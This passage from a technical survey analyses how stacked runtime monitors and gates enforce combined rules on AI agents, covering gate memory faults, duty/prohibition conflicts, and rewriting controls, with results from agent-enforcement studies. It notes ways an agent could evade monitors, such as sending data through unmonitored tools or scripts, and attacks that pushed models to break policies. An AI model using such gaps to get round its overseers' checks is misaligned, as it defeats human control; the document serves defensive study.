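3. Each gate's memory depends only on the committed trace.

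To see why, suppose the committed prefix *w* is good for every constraint and the agent proposes an action *a*. By the third condition, each gate is in the same state as if it had run alone on *w*. A sound and transparent gate in that state allows *a* exactly when *wa* is good for its constraint. If all the gates allow *a*, then *wa* is good for each constraint, and because the constraints are prohibitions, it is good for the conjunction. If any gate refuses, the committed prefix is still *w*. The committed trace therefore never has a bad prefix, so the stack is sound. It is also transparent, because a run that satisfies the conjunction satisfies each constraint, so no gate refuses any of its actions.

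The argument applies even when gates watch the same kinds of events, so it covers the assistant. The proposition by Ng and colleagues does not cover the assistant because it is about monitors with separate events.

The second condition fails if one control rewrites an action after another has approved it, which Case 3 covers. The third condition is easier to break by accident. Suppose the operations team requires the assistant to back up a folder before deleting it, and the security team forbids copying files to storage outside the company. The operations gate records a backup as done when the assistant proposes it.

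1. The assistant proposes copying a project folder to an outside storage service. The operations gate allows this and records that the folder has a backup. The security gate blocks it, so no copy exists.
2. The assistant proposes deleting the folder. The operations gate finds a backup on record and allows the deletion. The security gate has no rule about deletions and allows it too.

The committed trace contains a deletion with no backup before it, which is a bad prefix for the operations team's rule. Testing that team's gate alone would probably not reveal the fault, because every backup the assistant proposed would go ahead. The security gate worked correctly, but adding it led to a violation of the operations team's rule. This could not have happened with monitors that halt the run.

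The payment tally described earlier has the same fault, because it counted a transfer that another gate had blocked, but there the mistake made the gate too strict. A running total or a note that the assistant has read a confidential file adds restrictions, so a false entry makes the gate block too much, but a record of a backup, a login or an approval lifts a restriction, so a false entry can let a violation through. Rules of the form "no *b* before *a*" are therefore the first to check when someone adds a gate to a stack.

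The fix is to separate evaluation from updating. Each gate first checks the action without changing its memory. If every gate allows the action, it goes ahead and they all update, but if any gate blocks it, none of them update. In the example, the security gate blocks the backup, so the operations gate has no backup on record and blocks the deletion.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for a single monitor and calls it the "intercept-evaluate-commit cycle". The monitor suspends the tool call, computes the state that would result, and discards that state if the policy forbids it. In a stack, no monitor can commit the new state until it has every monitor's verdict.

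*Tether* applies the same idea to the action itself. It runs each command in a disposable layer of the file system, holds back outgoing network requests, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits everything the command did. *Tether* includes Lean 4 proofs that a denied action leaves the policy's state unchanged and that the order of the rules does not matter. These proofs cover rules inside one engine, so gates that different teams deploy as separate programs have no such guarantee unless the platform reports the final outcome to each gate.

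Reordering the gates is a weaker repair. If the security gate ran first and a refusal ended the evaluation, the operations gate would never have received the proposed backup. But if each gate can block an action that the other records, neither order is safe.

Even when gates separate evaluation from updating, an allowed action can still fail, for example because a disk is full, so a gate should record a backup only after the backup has succeeded. Agent-C's rule for a shop's customer service agent similarly checks for success. Before the agent can look up an order, the trace must contain a successful call to the tool that identifies the customer, and the customer it returned must own the order.

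Gates also must not evaluate two proposals against the same memory. If the assistant requests two $600 transfers at once and the cap gate checks both against a total of $0, it allows both. The gates have to finish with one action before they check the next, or reserve the money when they allow the first transfer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, which presents Agent-C, explicitly makes the related assumption that no other process changes the tools' state while the agent runs.

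### Rules with different vocabularies

Teams usually write rules about the events they care about. The finance team's cap is written in terms of transfers and days, and the file rule in terms of files and emails. To compare such rules, we have to restate them over a common trace that contains every kind of step.

Suppose a rule is a safety property over its own set of steps. A full trace satisfies the lifted rule if deleting every step outside that set leaves a sequence with no bad prefix. The lifted rule is also a safety property, because any violation shows up after finitely many of the rule's own steps, which all occur within some finite prefix of the full trace. For an automaton, lifting means adding transitions that leave the state unchanged on steps outside the rule's set. The theorem about intersections then applies to the lifted rules.

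Lifting can change what a rule's wording means. Suppose the finance team writes "after a transfer, the next step is a log entry" and considers only transfers and log entries. The lifted rule permits any number of emails between the transfer and the log entry, while the same words applied directly to the full trace permit none.

A bigger problem is that the same kind of action can appear under several names. Schneider warns that his automaton for "no Send after FileRead" captures the intended policy only if every way of sending a message registers as a Send. Some ways may be obvious and others "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A file rule that covers only the assistant's email tool would miss a calendar invitation with payroll figures in its description. If the assistant could run shell commands, a short script could upload the figures to a website. The gates might then enforce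 the conjunction perfectly on the trace they monitor while the assistant does what the security team wanted to prevent.

One remedy is to give the agent few enough tools that someone can list every way of sending. Another is to classify actions by their effects instead of their names. *Tether* does this for terminal agents. It observes the requests a command makes to the operating system and translates them into eleven abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading.

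In the paper's main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites it with a confidential inventory, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because copying the inventory also copied its "sensitive" label. Tether cannot trace exactly which data a script used, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as derived from the first, whether or not it was.

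The evaluation used 344 adversarial and 1,590 benign recorded coding-agent runs from two collections. Among the runs that Tether could trace fully, it stopped every attack and wrongly blocked 2.3% of benign runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. The 100% success rate against attacks excludes those that go through databases or background services, which Tether can only block entirely, and those that break no rule about the flow of data. The result is therefore good evidence that the translation works within its vocabulary, but it only weakly indicates how Tether would perform against attackers who look for ways around it.

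The trace must also be trustworthy. Schneider requires that the automaton's input match what the program really does and that the program be unable to alter the automaton's state. This is harder with AI agents because part of the trace is text from outside. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), policies that use the relations between events are better at distinguishing harmful runs from harmless ones, but they also depend on content that an attacker can write. For example, a rule that permits payments only to accounts named in an earlier message would not stop an attacker who can send the assistant a message. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for packaged agent skills, therefore checks the calls that the hosting environment observes and does not rely on the agent, or the text that steers it, to follow the rules.

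### How many rules are prohibitions

Two studies give a rough idea of how many of the rules people want for agents are suitable for gates. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 policies for areas such as privacy, software deployment and compliance. Their policy language, whose seven forms all compile to finite automata, could express all 15. Their monitors processed 1,000 events in 4 milliseconds, so speed was no obstacle. As the paper acknowledges, the same people designed the language and chose the policies, so requirements that did not fit were unlikely to come up.

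A policy can be enforceable by an automaton without being a prohibition. At least nine of the 15 policies are prohibitions: three forbid an action outright, five have the form "*a*, then eventually *b*", and one extends that form to a chain of three actions. Doing nothing can break the policy that requires something to hold at every step until something else happens. It can also break the two that require a response within a fixed number of steps, at least if idle steps count. The remaining three combine other policies, so whether they are prohibitions depends on their parts.

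Xavier and colleagues interpret "*a*, then eventually *b*" as "*b* must occur before *a* occurs again". This makes the rule a prohibition, and so a safety property, although it looks like a liveness property. It also weakens the rule. One of their policies requires approval to follow deployment, so an agent can deploy once without any approval, and the monitor detects a violation only if the agent deploys again without approval. A company that wants a person to approve each deployment needs a rule that requires approval first.

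In the other study, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) mostly did not write the rules they examined. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, then examined the rules in two of them, one for customer service and one for a voice assistant in a car. For a third benchmark, which concerns medical records and had no safety policy, they used language models to generate a policy.

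Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%:

- 42 of 51 in customer service
- 17 of 18 in the car
- 34 of 57 in medical records

The rest concerned matters such as tone, invented information and common sense.

About two thirds of the enforceable requirements needed only a check on a tool call before it was executed, for example that the customer who wants to cancel a ticket owns it. Only five needed information-flow tracking or rules about the order of events. The simple checks make stacking easier, because a gate that uses only the proposed call and the current database has no internal state that could become incorrect. One of the study's methods, however, replaces the agent's message with a fixed template, which is a kind of rewriting rather than pure blocking.

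The 74% figure applies to agents with a narrow job. Only five of the 80 benchmarks stated checkable rules for an agent's behaviour across all its tasks, and none of those five concerned a general-purpose agent. The requirements for an agent that can browse the web and run arbitrary commands may be much harder to reduce to checks on calls.

### Effects on task success

To test whether an agent that keeps running into gates completes fewer tasks, Hong and colleagues ran each benchmark with and without enforcement. The agent's instructions contained the full policy in both conditions. Without enforcement, the checks recorded violations but did not stop them.

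*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports a similar comparison for Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Agent-C combines all the rules into one logical formula. Before each call, a solver checks whether the trace so far, plus the call, has some continuation that satisfies the formula. If no such continuation exists, the model must generate a different call.

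The table shows results on ordinary tasks, without attacks by the benchmark's designers. The customer service tasks in the first study also concern an airline.

| Enforcement | Tasks | Model | Runs that broke a rule without enforcement | Task success without enforcement | Task success with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic guardrails | Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Symbolic guardrails | Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
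| Symbolic guardrails | Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Symbolic guardrails | Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Agent-C | Shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Agent-C | Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Agent-C | Shop | GPT-5 | 8% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Agent-C | Airline | GPT-5 | 29% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With enforcement, no run broke an enforced rule, but this follows from the construction and is not an independent finding about the models. The models are no longer the newest, and the first two rows suggest that stronger models break fewer rules without enforcement. Attacks lowered compliance, though. When simulated customers tried to get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to break the shop's rules, it complied with the policy in only 24% of runs without Agent-C.

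Task success rose in every row, but in the study of symbolic guardrails, only the gains for the car and medical records are statistically significant. The airline results, which come from only 50 tasks, are not. The medical gain depends on the baseline. When the agent could send arbitrary web requests instead of using eight purpose-built tools, it succeeded on 64% of tasks without enforcement, which is not significantly different from 67%.

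In the Agent-C figures, a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it and obeyed the policy, so some of the gain may come from tasks that the agent previously completed by breaking a rule. Agent-C also enforces some duties, such as closing a file after opening it, so its results cover more than prohibitions. If the agent stops while a duty is outstanding, the run ends in an error state.

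Hong and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and offer an explanation for the gains. When a gate blocks a call, it returns a message identifying the violated requirement, so the agent can try something else. Without the gate, the agent would have carried out the wrong action and finished. If this explanation is right, a gate that blocks calls without giving a reason may help much less.

Enforcement did have drawbacks. With the open model Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without enforcement. On the airline tasks, the same model succeeded slightly less often with Agent-C (35.8%) than with AgentSpec (38.7%), an older rule-based system, but about a fifth of the AgentSpec runs broke the policy.

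## Case 2: a prohibition and a duty that cannot both be kept

A company's support agent answers complaints under two rules from different teams. The customer team's deadline rule requires a reply to every complaint within three ticks of a clock, which might tick once an hour. The legal team's approval rule forbids any reply that a human reviewer has not yet approved. For simplicity, only one complaint is open at a time, and the only relevant steps are complaints, ticks, approvals and replies. Time never stops, so every trace contains infinitely many ticks.

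Both rules are safety properties because nothing that happens later can repair a violation. A trace breaks the deadline rule at the fourth tick after a complaint if no reply has gone out in between. A trace breaks the approval rule when an unapproved reply goes out.

A monitor can also enforce each rule alone. For the deadline rule, a monitor that can send messages sends a reply itself at the third tick after a complaint if the agent has not replied. For the approval rule, a gate blocks every reply that has no approval.

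The conjunction is a safety property by the theorem on intersections, and it is not empty, because a run in which the reviewer promptly approves each reply satisfies both rules. Yet no monitor can enforce it, because a monitor controls neither the clock nor the reviewer. If a customer complains and four ticks pass without an approval, any reply sent before the fourth tick broke the approval rule, and if none was sent, the fourth tick broke the deadline rule.

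In the earlier conflict between the log entry and the receipt, the transfer itself produced a bad prefix for the conjunction. Here, a complaint leaves the prefix good, because the reviewer may still approve a reply in time. The continuation that makes a prefix good can include helpful steps by other people, but to enforce a property, a monitor needs a way to comply whatever other people do.

This doesn't contradict Ray's theorem about which properties a gate can enforce, because the step that makes the prefix bad can be a tick, which no gate can block.

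### Steps a monitor can stop, cause or only observe

The limit on waiting time from Case 1, which Schneider calls real-time availability, has the same problem. If the limit is measured in the program's execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program, since a halted program takes no steps, but this doesn't help the person who is waiting.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this distinction into the definition of safety. They divide steps into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent by stopping the system, and only observable ones, such as clock ticks or an administrator's change to someone's permissions. Let *U* be the set of traces that can occur, including finite ones, and *O* the set of only observable steps. Their generalised safety condition requires that every trace *t* in *U* meet the condition

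If a trace *t* is not in *P*, then for some *n* ≥ 0 its prefix *tₙ* of length *n* does not end in a member of *O*, and no continuation *u* makes *tₙu* a member of both *P* and *U*.

Every violation must therefore have a bad prefix that ends in a step the monitor could have prevented. If *O* is empty and *U* contains every trace, this condition is the ordinary definition of safety for finite and infinite runs.

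Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor that can only stop a system can enforce *P* exactly when *P* meets this condition, an algorithm can decide which finite traces have a compliant continuation, and the empty trace complies. (The theorem assumes that an algorithm can also decide which finite traces belong to *U*.) One of their examples forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule even though it can't prevent failures or ticks, because only a login can break it. Another example restates the deadline rule by requiring a delivery within three time units of each request. The monitor has to accept a request followed by three ticks, and then it can't prevent the fourth.

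The three rules of the email and payment assistant pass the test. The monitor can observe the user's revocation but not block it. However, only an email or a transfer can violate the revocation rule, and the monitor can block both.

The monitors in that theorem cannot make anything happen. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, distinguish actions that a monitor can both block and insert, only insert, only block, or only observe. They list sending an email as an action that a monitor can block but not insert. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, treat this as an engineering matter, since what a monitor can cause or suppress depends on the interface the system gives it. Both views partly apply to the support agent, because a monitor can easily send a prewritten message but probably can't write an answer that deals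 with the complaint.

The monitor should not be able to insert approvals. If it could write "approved" into the log, it could satisfy both rules without any human reading the reply. Khoury and Hallé quote an earlier observation that a monitor cannot insert an action that depends on a secret key it lacks, so a simple safeguard would be for the reviewer to sign each approval with a private key.

The deadline rule also needs a monitor that can act without waiting for an event. Hublet and colleagues distinguish commands that a monitor sends in response to events from those it sends on its own. A gate that runs only when the agent proposes a tool call will miss the deadline if the agent proposes nothing, so the company also needs a timer.

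Control engineers study the same problem as supervisory control, in which a supervisor restricts which events can occur in a machine or factory. *Bounded-Time Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2024) reviews the standard timed version.

In that version, a supervisor can disable some events and force others to happen before the next tick. *Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2013) states that a forced event can pre-empt the tick only if it is eligible to occur at that moment. The support agent's two rules conflict because the deadline rule relies on forcing a reply before the fourth tick, and the approval rule makes that reply ineligible.

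### When enforceable rules stay enforceable together

The conflict needs a monitor that causes actions. If monitors only stop a system, and a stopped run counts as compliant, the conjunction of two enforceable properties is enforceable. To prove it, let *P* and *Q* both satisfy the three conditions of Basin and colleagues for the same *U* and *O*. The conjunction then satisfies them too:

1. A trace in *U* that violates the conjunction violates one of the two properties, say *P*. It therefore has a prefix that does not end in a member of *O* and has no continuation in *P* ∩ *U*. That prefix has no continuation in the conjunction either, so the conjunction meets the generalised safety condition.
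2. Suppose a finite trace *w* has a continuation in *P* and another in *Q*, both possible in *U*. Then *w* itself belongs to *P*. Otherwise some prefix of *w* would have no continuation in *P*, but the compliant continuation of *w* is one. For the same reason *w* belongs to *Q*, and so to the conjunction. An algorithm can therefore decide whether *w* has a continuation in the conjunction by checking *P* and *Q* in turn.
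3. The empty trace belongs to both properties, and so to the conjunction.

Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) gives a version of this result for supervisors that only disable events. A set of event sequences is controllable if every uncontrollable event that can occur after a prefix of one of its sequences produces another such prefix. If two controllable sets contain all their own prefixes, their intersection is also controllable, because an uncontrollable event that cannot lead out of either set cannot lead out of their intersection.

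In their factory example, two machines fill a buffer, a third empties it, and the rules cover overflow, underflow and the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all the rules had 96 states and 302 transitions. Several small supervisors running together had exactly the same effect on the factory.

Even so, the agent may be unable to finish its work. Suppose the finance team forbids a refund until the agent has closed the complaint, and the customer team forbids closing the complaint until the agent has paid the refund. Both rules are prohibitions, so gates can enforce them together by the argument in Case 1. The agent can always finish under either rule alone, but under both it can never pay the refund or close the complaint.

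Ramadge and Wonham call two sets of completed tasks nonconflicting if every sequence that can still lead to a task in each set can also lead to a task that is in both. If two supervisors each leave a way to finish, they leave one together exactly when the tasks they permit are nonconflicting. Here that condition fails as soon as the complaint arrives. *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, an earlier paper by Wonham and Ramadge, poses the general problem of combining the controls for individual restrictions into control for their intersection.

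### Finding the states where a monitor can keep every rule

A company can find conflicts like the support agent's before it deploys anything, by working backwards from the violations. The computation starts with *W*₀, the set of all states of the product automaton in which no rule is broken. Given *Wₖ*, the next set *Wₖ*₊₁ keeps a state of *Wₖ* if at least one of these conditions is met:

- Every possible step that the monitor can only observe leads to a state in *Wₖ*.
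- The monitor can cause an action that happens before anything else and leads to a state in *Wₖ*.

The first condition concerns only steps that the monitor cannot stop. Both conditions follow a test in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024), where a supervisor can force an event ahead of any other event, not only ahead of the clock.

The procedure ends when a round deletes nothing, which must happen if there are finitely many states. The remaining states are a fixed point of the procedure, and the monitor can keep every rule starting from any of them. No larger set has this property. The union of any two sets that meet the conditions also meets them, so a largest such set exists, and the procedure never deletes any of its members.

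The support agent has nine unbroken states. In one, no complaint is open. In U0, U1, U2 and U3, a complaint has been open for 0, 1, 2 and 3 ticks respectively, and the reviewer has not approved a reply. In A0, A1, A2 and A3, the reviewer has approved a reply that the agent has not yet sent. The monitor can stop or cause a reply but can only observe the other steps.

| Round | State deleted | Reason |
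|---|---|---|
| 1 | U3 | a tick breaks the deadline rule and a reply breaks the approval rule |
| 2 | U2 | a tick leads to U3 and a reply breaks the approval rule |
| 3 | U1 | a tick leads to U2 and a reply breaks the approval rule |
| 4 | U0 | a tick leads to U1 and a reply breaks the approval rule |
| 5 | No open complaint | a new complaint leads to U0 |
| 6 | A3 | a tick breaks the deadline rule and a reply leads to "no open complaint" |
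| 7 | A2 | a tick leads to A3 and a reply leads to "no open complaint" |
| 8 | A1 | a tick leads to A2 and a reply leads to "no open complaint" |
| 9 | A0 | a tick leads to A1 and a reply leads to "no open complaint" |

No state survives. Even an approved complaint offers no lasting safety, because the next customer may complain while the reviewer is away.

The result is different if each team runs the computation for its own rule alone. Under the deadline rule, the monitor can send a reply in U3 or A3, so the computation deletes no states. Under the approval rule, ticks are harmless and the monitor can block unapproved replies, so the computation again deletes none. The intersection of the two results therefore contains all nine states, while the joint computation keeps none. Both teams could verify their rules correctly and still deploy a stack that will fail when the reviewer is slow.

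Ramadge and Wonham prove that this gap cannot arise when supervisors only disable events and each set contains every prefix of its members. The largest controllable part of the intersection is then the intersection of the sets' largest controllable parts.

Roşu's procedure for finding jointly good prefixes would not reveal the conflict either. It deletes a prefix only if no step can extend it within the rules, and all nine states have such a step. Even in U3, the reviewer could approve a reply and the agent could send it before the next tick. A dead end can therefore arise either because the rules contradict each other whatever happens next or because compliance depends on someone the monitor does not control.

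*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) applies this kind of computation to hardware. The shield is a component that corrects a circuit's outputs when they would break a rule. It cannot halt the circuit or add time steps, so it cannot escape a conflict by waiting. The method first combines all the safety properties into one automaton, then treats the remaining problem as a game between the system and its environment, and computes the states from which the system can always win.

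In one example, a state breaks no rule, but whether a violation follows depends only on the next input, so the shield has to intervene one step earlier, before the system enters that state. In another example, a traffic light must never show green to both roads, must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and must show red to both before switching from one road to the other. These rules are compatible because, from any state where none has been broken, the shield can keep them all whatever inputs follow. The tool built this shield in a fraction of a second.

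Bloem and colleagues also state a necessary condition that people can check without software: for every sequence of inputs, some sequence of outputs must satisfy the rules. Someone checking the stack for conflicts can look for a sequence of inputs to which every possible response breaks a rule. For the support agent, this happens when the human reviewer does not reply.

Passing this check does not guarantee that a monitor exists, because a monitor has to act before later inputs arrive. Suppose one rule requires a holding message before the first tick if no approval arrives by the fourth, and another forbids a holding message if an approval does arrive by then. Always sending the message satisfies the first rule, never sending it satisfies the second, and for each thing the human reviewer might do, one of these choices satisfies both. But the monitor must choose before the first tick, and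 the right choice depends on whether an approval arrives by the fourth.

The exact computation can take much longer for larger stacks of constraints. Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. Basin and colleagues show that deciding enforceability is PSPACE-complete for policies written as finite automata, so probably no fast method works for all of them. For policies written as pushdown automata, which add an unlimited memory stack, no algorithm can decide enforceability in every case.

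### Response rules in agent policy languages

Several policy languages for AI agents can express duties, but their monitors do less to enforce duties than prohibitions. *VIGIL* has three forms of duty. The first requires every event of one kind to be followed by an event of another kind, and the second requires the following event to occur within a fixed number of events. The third depends only on the state at the end of the run, so a later event can supersede an earlier one.

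The monitor blocks a pending call that would break a prohibition or a precondition, but it checks open obligations only when the run ends. It can hardly check a duty with no deadline any earlier, because the response might still come. *VIGIL* describes its policies as safety properties over finite traces, but a plain response rule is not a safety property by the definitions used here, because a run that ended without the response could be extended to include it.

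The bounded form resembles Schneider's limit on execution steps because it counts events in the trace rather than time. An agent that must reply within three events but makes no further calls never reaches the limit. The failure appears only when the run ends, so the rule does not help a customer who has been waiting for two days.

The monitor also checks each rule with a separate query to a logic solver. Given the approval rule and a bounded version of the deadline rule, it would block an unapproved reply and later report that the reply was missing. Both verdicts would be correct, but the company would not learn from them in advance that the rules conflict.

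*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, whose policies are logical rules over facts that are either true or false. The language has no built-in notion of time, so policy writers must track timestamps by hand. The paper leaves operators for duties with deadlines to future work.

Agent-C, from Case 1, looks further ahead by checking before each call whether some continuation would satisfy all the rules together. This can catch the conflict between the log entry and the receipt before any money moves. It would not catch the support agent's conflict, because until it is too late, there is always a possible continuation in which the reviewer approves.

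### Ways out of the conflict

When a policy is unenforceable, Hublet and colleagues suggest giving the monitor more capabilities, changing the policy, or changing the vocabulary it is written in, starting with whichever requires the least change. In privacy law, their subject, a technical expert and a legal expert have to agree that the new version is still an acceptable reading of the original. The two teams behind the support agent need a similar discussion, because with each remedy below, one of them may lose something it wants.

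**Refusing the first step** works when the agent takes that step itself. For example, a gate can refuse a transfer that would require both an immediate log entry and an immediate receipt. Complaints come from customers, but the company could let the gate close the complaint form. The monitor can then stop complaints, and the backward computation ends after four rounds with five states left: the one with no open complaint and the four with an approved reply. In the state with no open complaint, the monitor has to refuse every new one, so the company keeps both rules but can no longer accept complaints.

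A better version opens the form only while a reviewer is on duty. That works if the reviewer always approves some reply in time. A promise to decide in time would not be enough, because the reviewer might reject every draft.

**A default action** gives the monitor something acceptable to do at the deadline. The legal team could approve a short template in advance, such as a note that a person is looking into the complaint, and the monitor could send it after the third tick. The computation then removes none of the nine states. However, the customer team has to accept an acknowledgement as a reply, and the legal team has to accept approving a template instead of each message. The customer's actual problem also no longer has a deadline unless someone writes another rule.

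**Priorities** settle which rule gives way. A stack in which any gate can block an action already puts approval first, because the approval gate will stop an unapproved reply even when the deadline rule requires one. The company may never have chosen that order, but it can make it explicit by rewriting the deadline rule to require a reply before the fourth tick only when approval arrives before then. A monitor can enforce this version together with the approval rule, since it only has to send replies that the reviewer has approved. The drawback is that a customer may wait forever if the reviewer never responds. For complaints, a late answer is often less harmful than a wrong promise, but for a warning about a gas leak, it would make more sense to put the deadline first.

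**Escalation** sends the reviewer a reminder or brings in a second one. It makes silence less likely but cannot rule it out, so it does not make the conjunction enforceable. It is still worth doing. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) describes strategies that guarantee success where possible and otherwise succeed if the environment cooperates. For the unchanged pair of rules, such a strategy would hold the reply and send it as soon as an approval arrived. *VIGIL* leaves the response to a blocked call to the company, which can halt the run, ask the user or return the agent's workspace to an earlier checkpoint. Returning to a checkpoint can restore a deleted file, but it cannot reduce the time a customer has already waited.

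These remedies can work in sequence, with a reminder after the first tick, a second reviewer after the next, and the template after the third. Only the template guarantees that the company meets the deadline, so both teams need to agree on its wording before the first complaint arrives.

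## Case 3: controls that rewrite actions

A company's assistant emails customers, and two teams have each installed a control that can edit an email before it goes out. The legal team requires every email to end with a 100-character disclaimer, and its control appends the disclaimer if it is missing. The operations team limits emails to 500 characters, and its control cuts off everything after the 500th character. Each control is sound for its own rule, because its output always complies, and transparent, because it leaves compliant emails unchanged.

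Now the assistant writes a reply of 450 characters with no disclaimer.

- If the disclaimer control runs first, the email grows to 550 characters. The length control then cuts it to 500, which removes the second half of the disclaimer.
- If the length control runs first, it changes nothing. The disclaimer control then makes the email 550 characters long, which is over the limit.

Running the controls repeatedly doesn't help. After the cut, the email ends with half a disclaimer, so the disclaimer control appends a whole one and the email reaches 600 characters. The length control cuts it back to the same 500 characters as before, and the cycle never ends.

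The two rules are still compatible, because the first 400 characters of the reply followed by the disclaimer would satisfy both. Both rules are also prohibitions, so their conjunction is a safety property. Two gates that only block could therefore enforce it, as in Case 1. The gates would reject the 450-character reply and leave the assistant to write a shorter one with the disclaimer.

Let *P* be the set of emails that end with the disclaimer and *Q* the set of emails within the length limit. The disclaimer control is a function *f* that maps every email into *P* and leaves members of *P* unchanged. The length control is a function *g* that does the same for *Q*. The company needs a function that maps every email into *P* ∩ *Q*. The email *g*(*f*(*x*)) is in *Q* because *g* ran last, but it is in *P* only if *g* keeps the disclaimer at the end. Here each control can break the other's rule,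 so neither order guarantees an email that satisfies both.

Transparency survives, because *f* and *g* both leave an email in *P* ∩ *Q* alone. Stacking controls of this kind therefore endangers only soundness.

A single control could shorten the reply to 400 characters and then append the disclaimer, but whoever writes it has to know both rules and choose among many compliant emails. The last 50 characters of the reply might contain the phone number the customer asked for, and *P* ∩ *Q* doesn't specify which 50 characters the customer can do without.

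### Edit automata

The standard model of a monitor that changes a run is the edit automaton, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analyse in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). When a program proposes an action, the automaton can suppress it or insert an action of its own while the program's action waits. With these two operations it can also accept an action, by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, or halt the program, by suppressing everything from then on. The disclaimer control inserts the longer email and suppresses the shorter one.

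Edit automata can enforce some properties that are not safety properties, because they can hold actions back. The automaton suppresses a series of actions while reporting to the program that they succeeded, then inserts them all once the series turns out to be acceptable, similar to how databases handle transactions.

Ligatti and colleagues count finite runs as complete. They call a property a renewal property if an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness.

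An edit automaton can enforce any renewal property soundly and transparently if the empty run complies and an algorithm can decide whether a finite run complies. The automaton holds actions back and releases them whenever the run so far complies. A compliant infinite run has infinitely many compliant prefixes, so the automaton eventually releases every action. If an infinite run violates the property, it has only finitely many compliant prefixes, and the output stops at the last one.

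Ray's rule from Case 1, that every payment must eventually have a confirmation, is a renewal property. A prefix complies with it if no payment comes after the last confirmation. An edit automaton holds a payment until a confirmation arrives and then releases both in order. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never goes out, and the committed trace still complies.

A gate over irreversible payments cannot do this, because it has to allow or block each payment immediately. Ray also shows that letting a gate substitute one action for another does not enlarge the class of properties it can enforce. The edit automaton's advantage here comes from its ability to wait, which a gate that rewrites actions immediately still lacks.

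In *Runtime Enforcement Monitors* (2011), Falcone, Mounier and colleagues give a systematic way to turn an automaton that recognises a property into a monitor with memory. Their method covers response properties, which include the payment rule.

In practice, a monitor cannot wait for an action's result before allowing the action. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Similarly, if a monitor holds a payment until the recipient confirms receipt, the payment waits forever, because the receipt cannot arrive before the money does. The monitor can hold the payment if the confirmation is instead the user pressing a button.

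The monitor must also keep the actions in order, so it has to delay everything the assistant does after the payment as well. If the assistant then reads its account balance, the monitor has to return a plausible made-up balance.

The rule becomes harder to enforce if each payment needs its own confirmation. Suppose the assistant makes payments 1 and 2, receives confirmation 1, makes payment 3, receives confirmation 2, and continues this way forever. Every payment eventually gets its confirmation, but at least one is always outstanding, so no prefix complies once payment 1 is made. Ligatti and colleagues use the same pattern, with a program that opens and closes resources, as an example of a non-renewal property. A company could hold each payment until its own confirmation arrives. Strict transparency forbids this because it changes the order of the actions, but the company may not mind.

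### Monitors in series and in parallel

Interference between monitors that change a program's behaviour is an old problem. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors* (2002), describe a file policy that closes any files a program leaves open and a logging policy that records what the program does. If both run side by side, the log misses those closings because the file policy performed them rather than the program.

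The remedy in that paper is a check before the policies run. For each policy, let *R* be the set of actions it regulates and *E* the set of actions it may suppress or initiate. Two policies may run in parallel only if

*E*₁ ∩ *R*₂ = *E*₂ ∩ *R*₁ = ∅.

The two email controls fail this check because both regulate and change emails. The language also lets a programmer run one policy on another's output. This permits more combinations, but the programmer must choose an order, and neither order is right for the email controls.

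Three years later, the same researchers built Polymer, a system for Java programs, and tested it on an email client (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005, *Composing Security Policies with Polymer*). Each policy returns a suggestion, such as allowing the action, running other code first or halting the program. A policy updates its memory only when the system follows its suggestion, much like the evaluate-then-commit rule in Case 1. Polymer also monitors the actions that policies perform, so a logging policy can record the closings.

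Polymer can combine policies by taking the most restrictive suggestion. This can settle whether an email is sent, but it cannot merge two different versions of the text. The policy language *PoCo* lets policies react to actions that other policies require, and includes a way to resolve conflicts between policies.

Exact results exist for monitors that only withhold actions. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues, 2021) studies monitors that release the longest compliant prefix of their input and hold the rest. Suppose one team allows at most three emails in total, and another wants emails sent in pairs, so the total is always even. The assistant proposes four emails.

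- If the cap runs first, it passes on three emails, and the pair monitor releases two of them. Both rules hold.
- If the pair monitor runs first, it passes on all four, and the cap lets three through. The number sent is odd.

Series composition works whenever the first monitor enforces a safety property. If a run complies with a safety property, every prefix of that run does too, so the second monitor cannot break the first rule by withholding the end of the run. Series composition also works for two co-safety properties, such as "the assistant sends at least one email", because these stay satisfied once a run has satisfied them. It does not always work for regular properties, which are those that a finite automaton can recognise.

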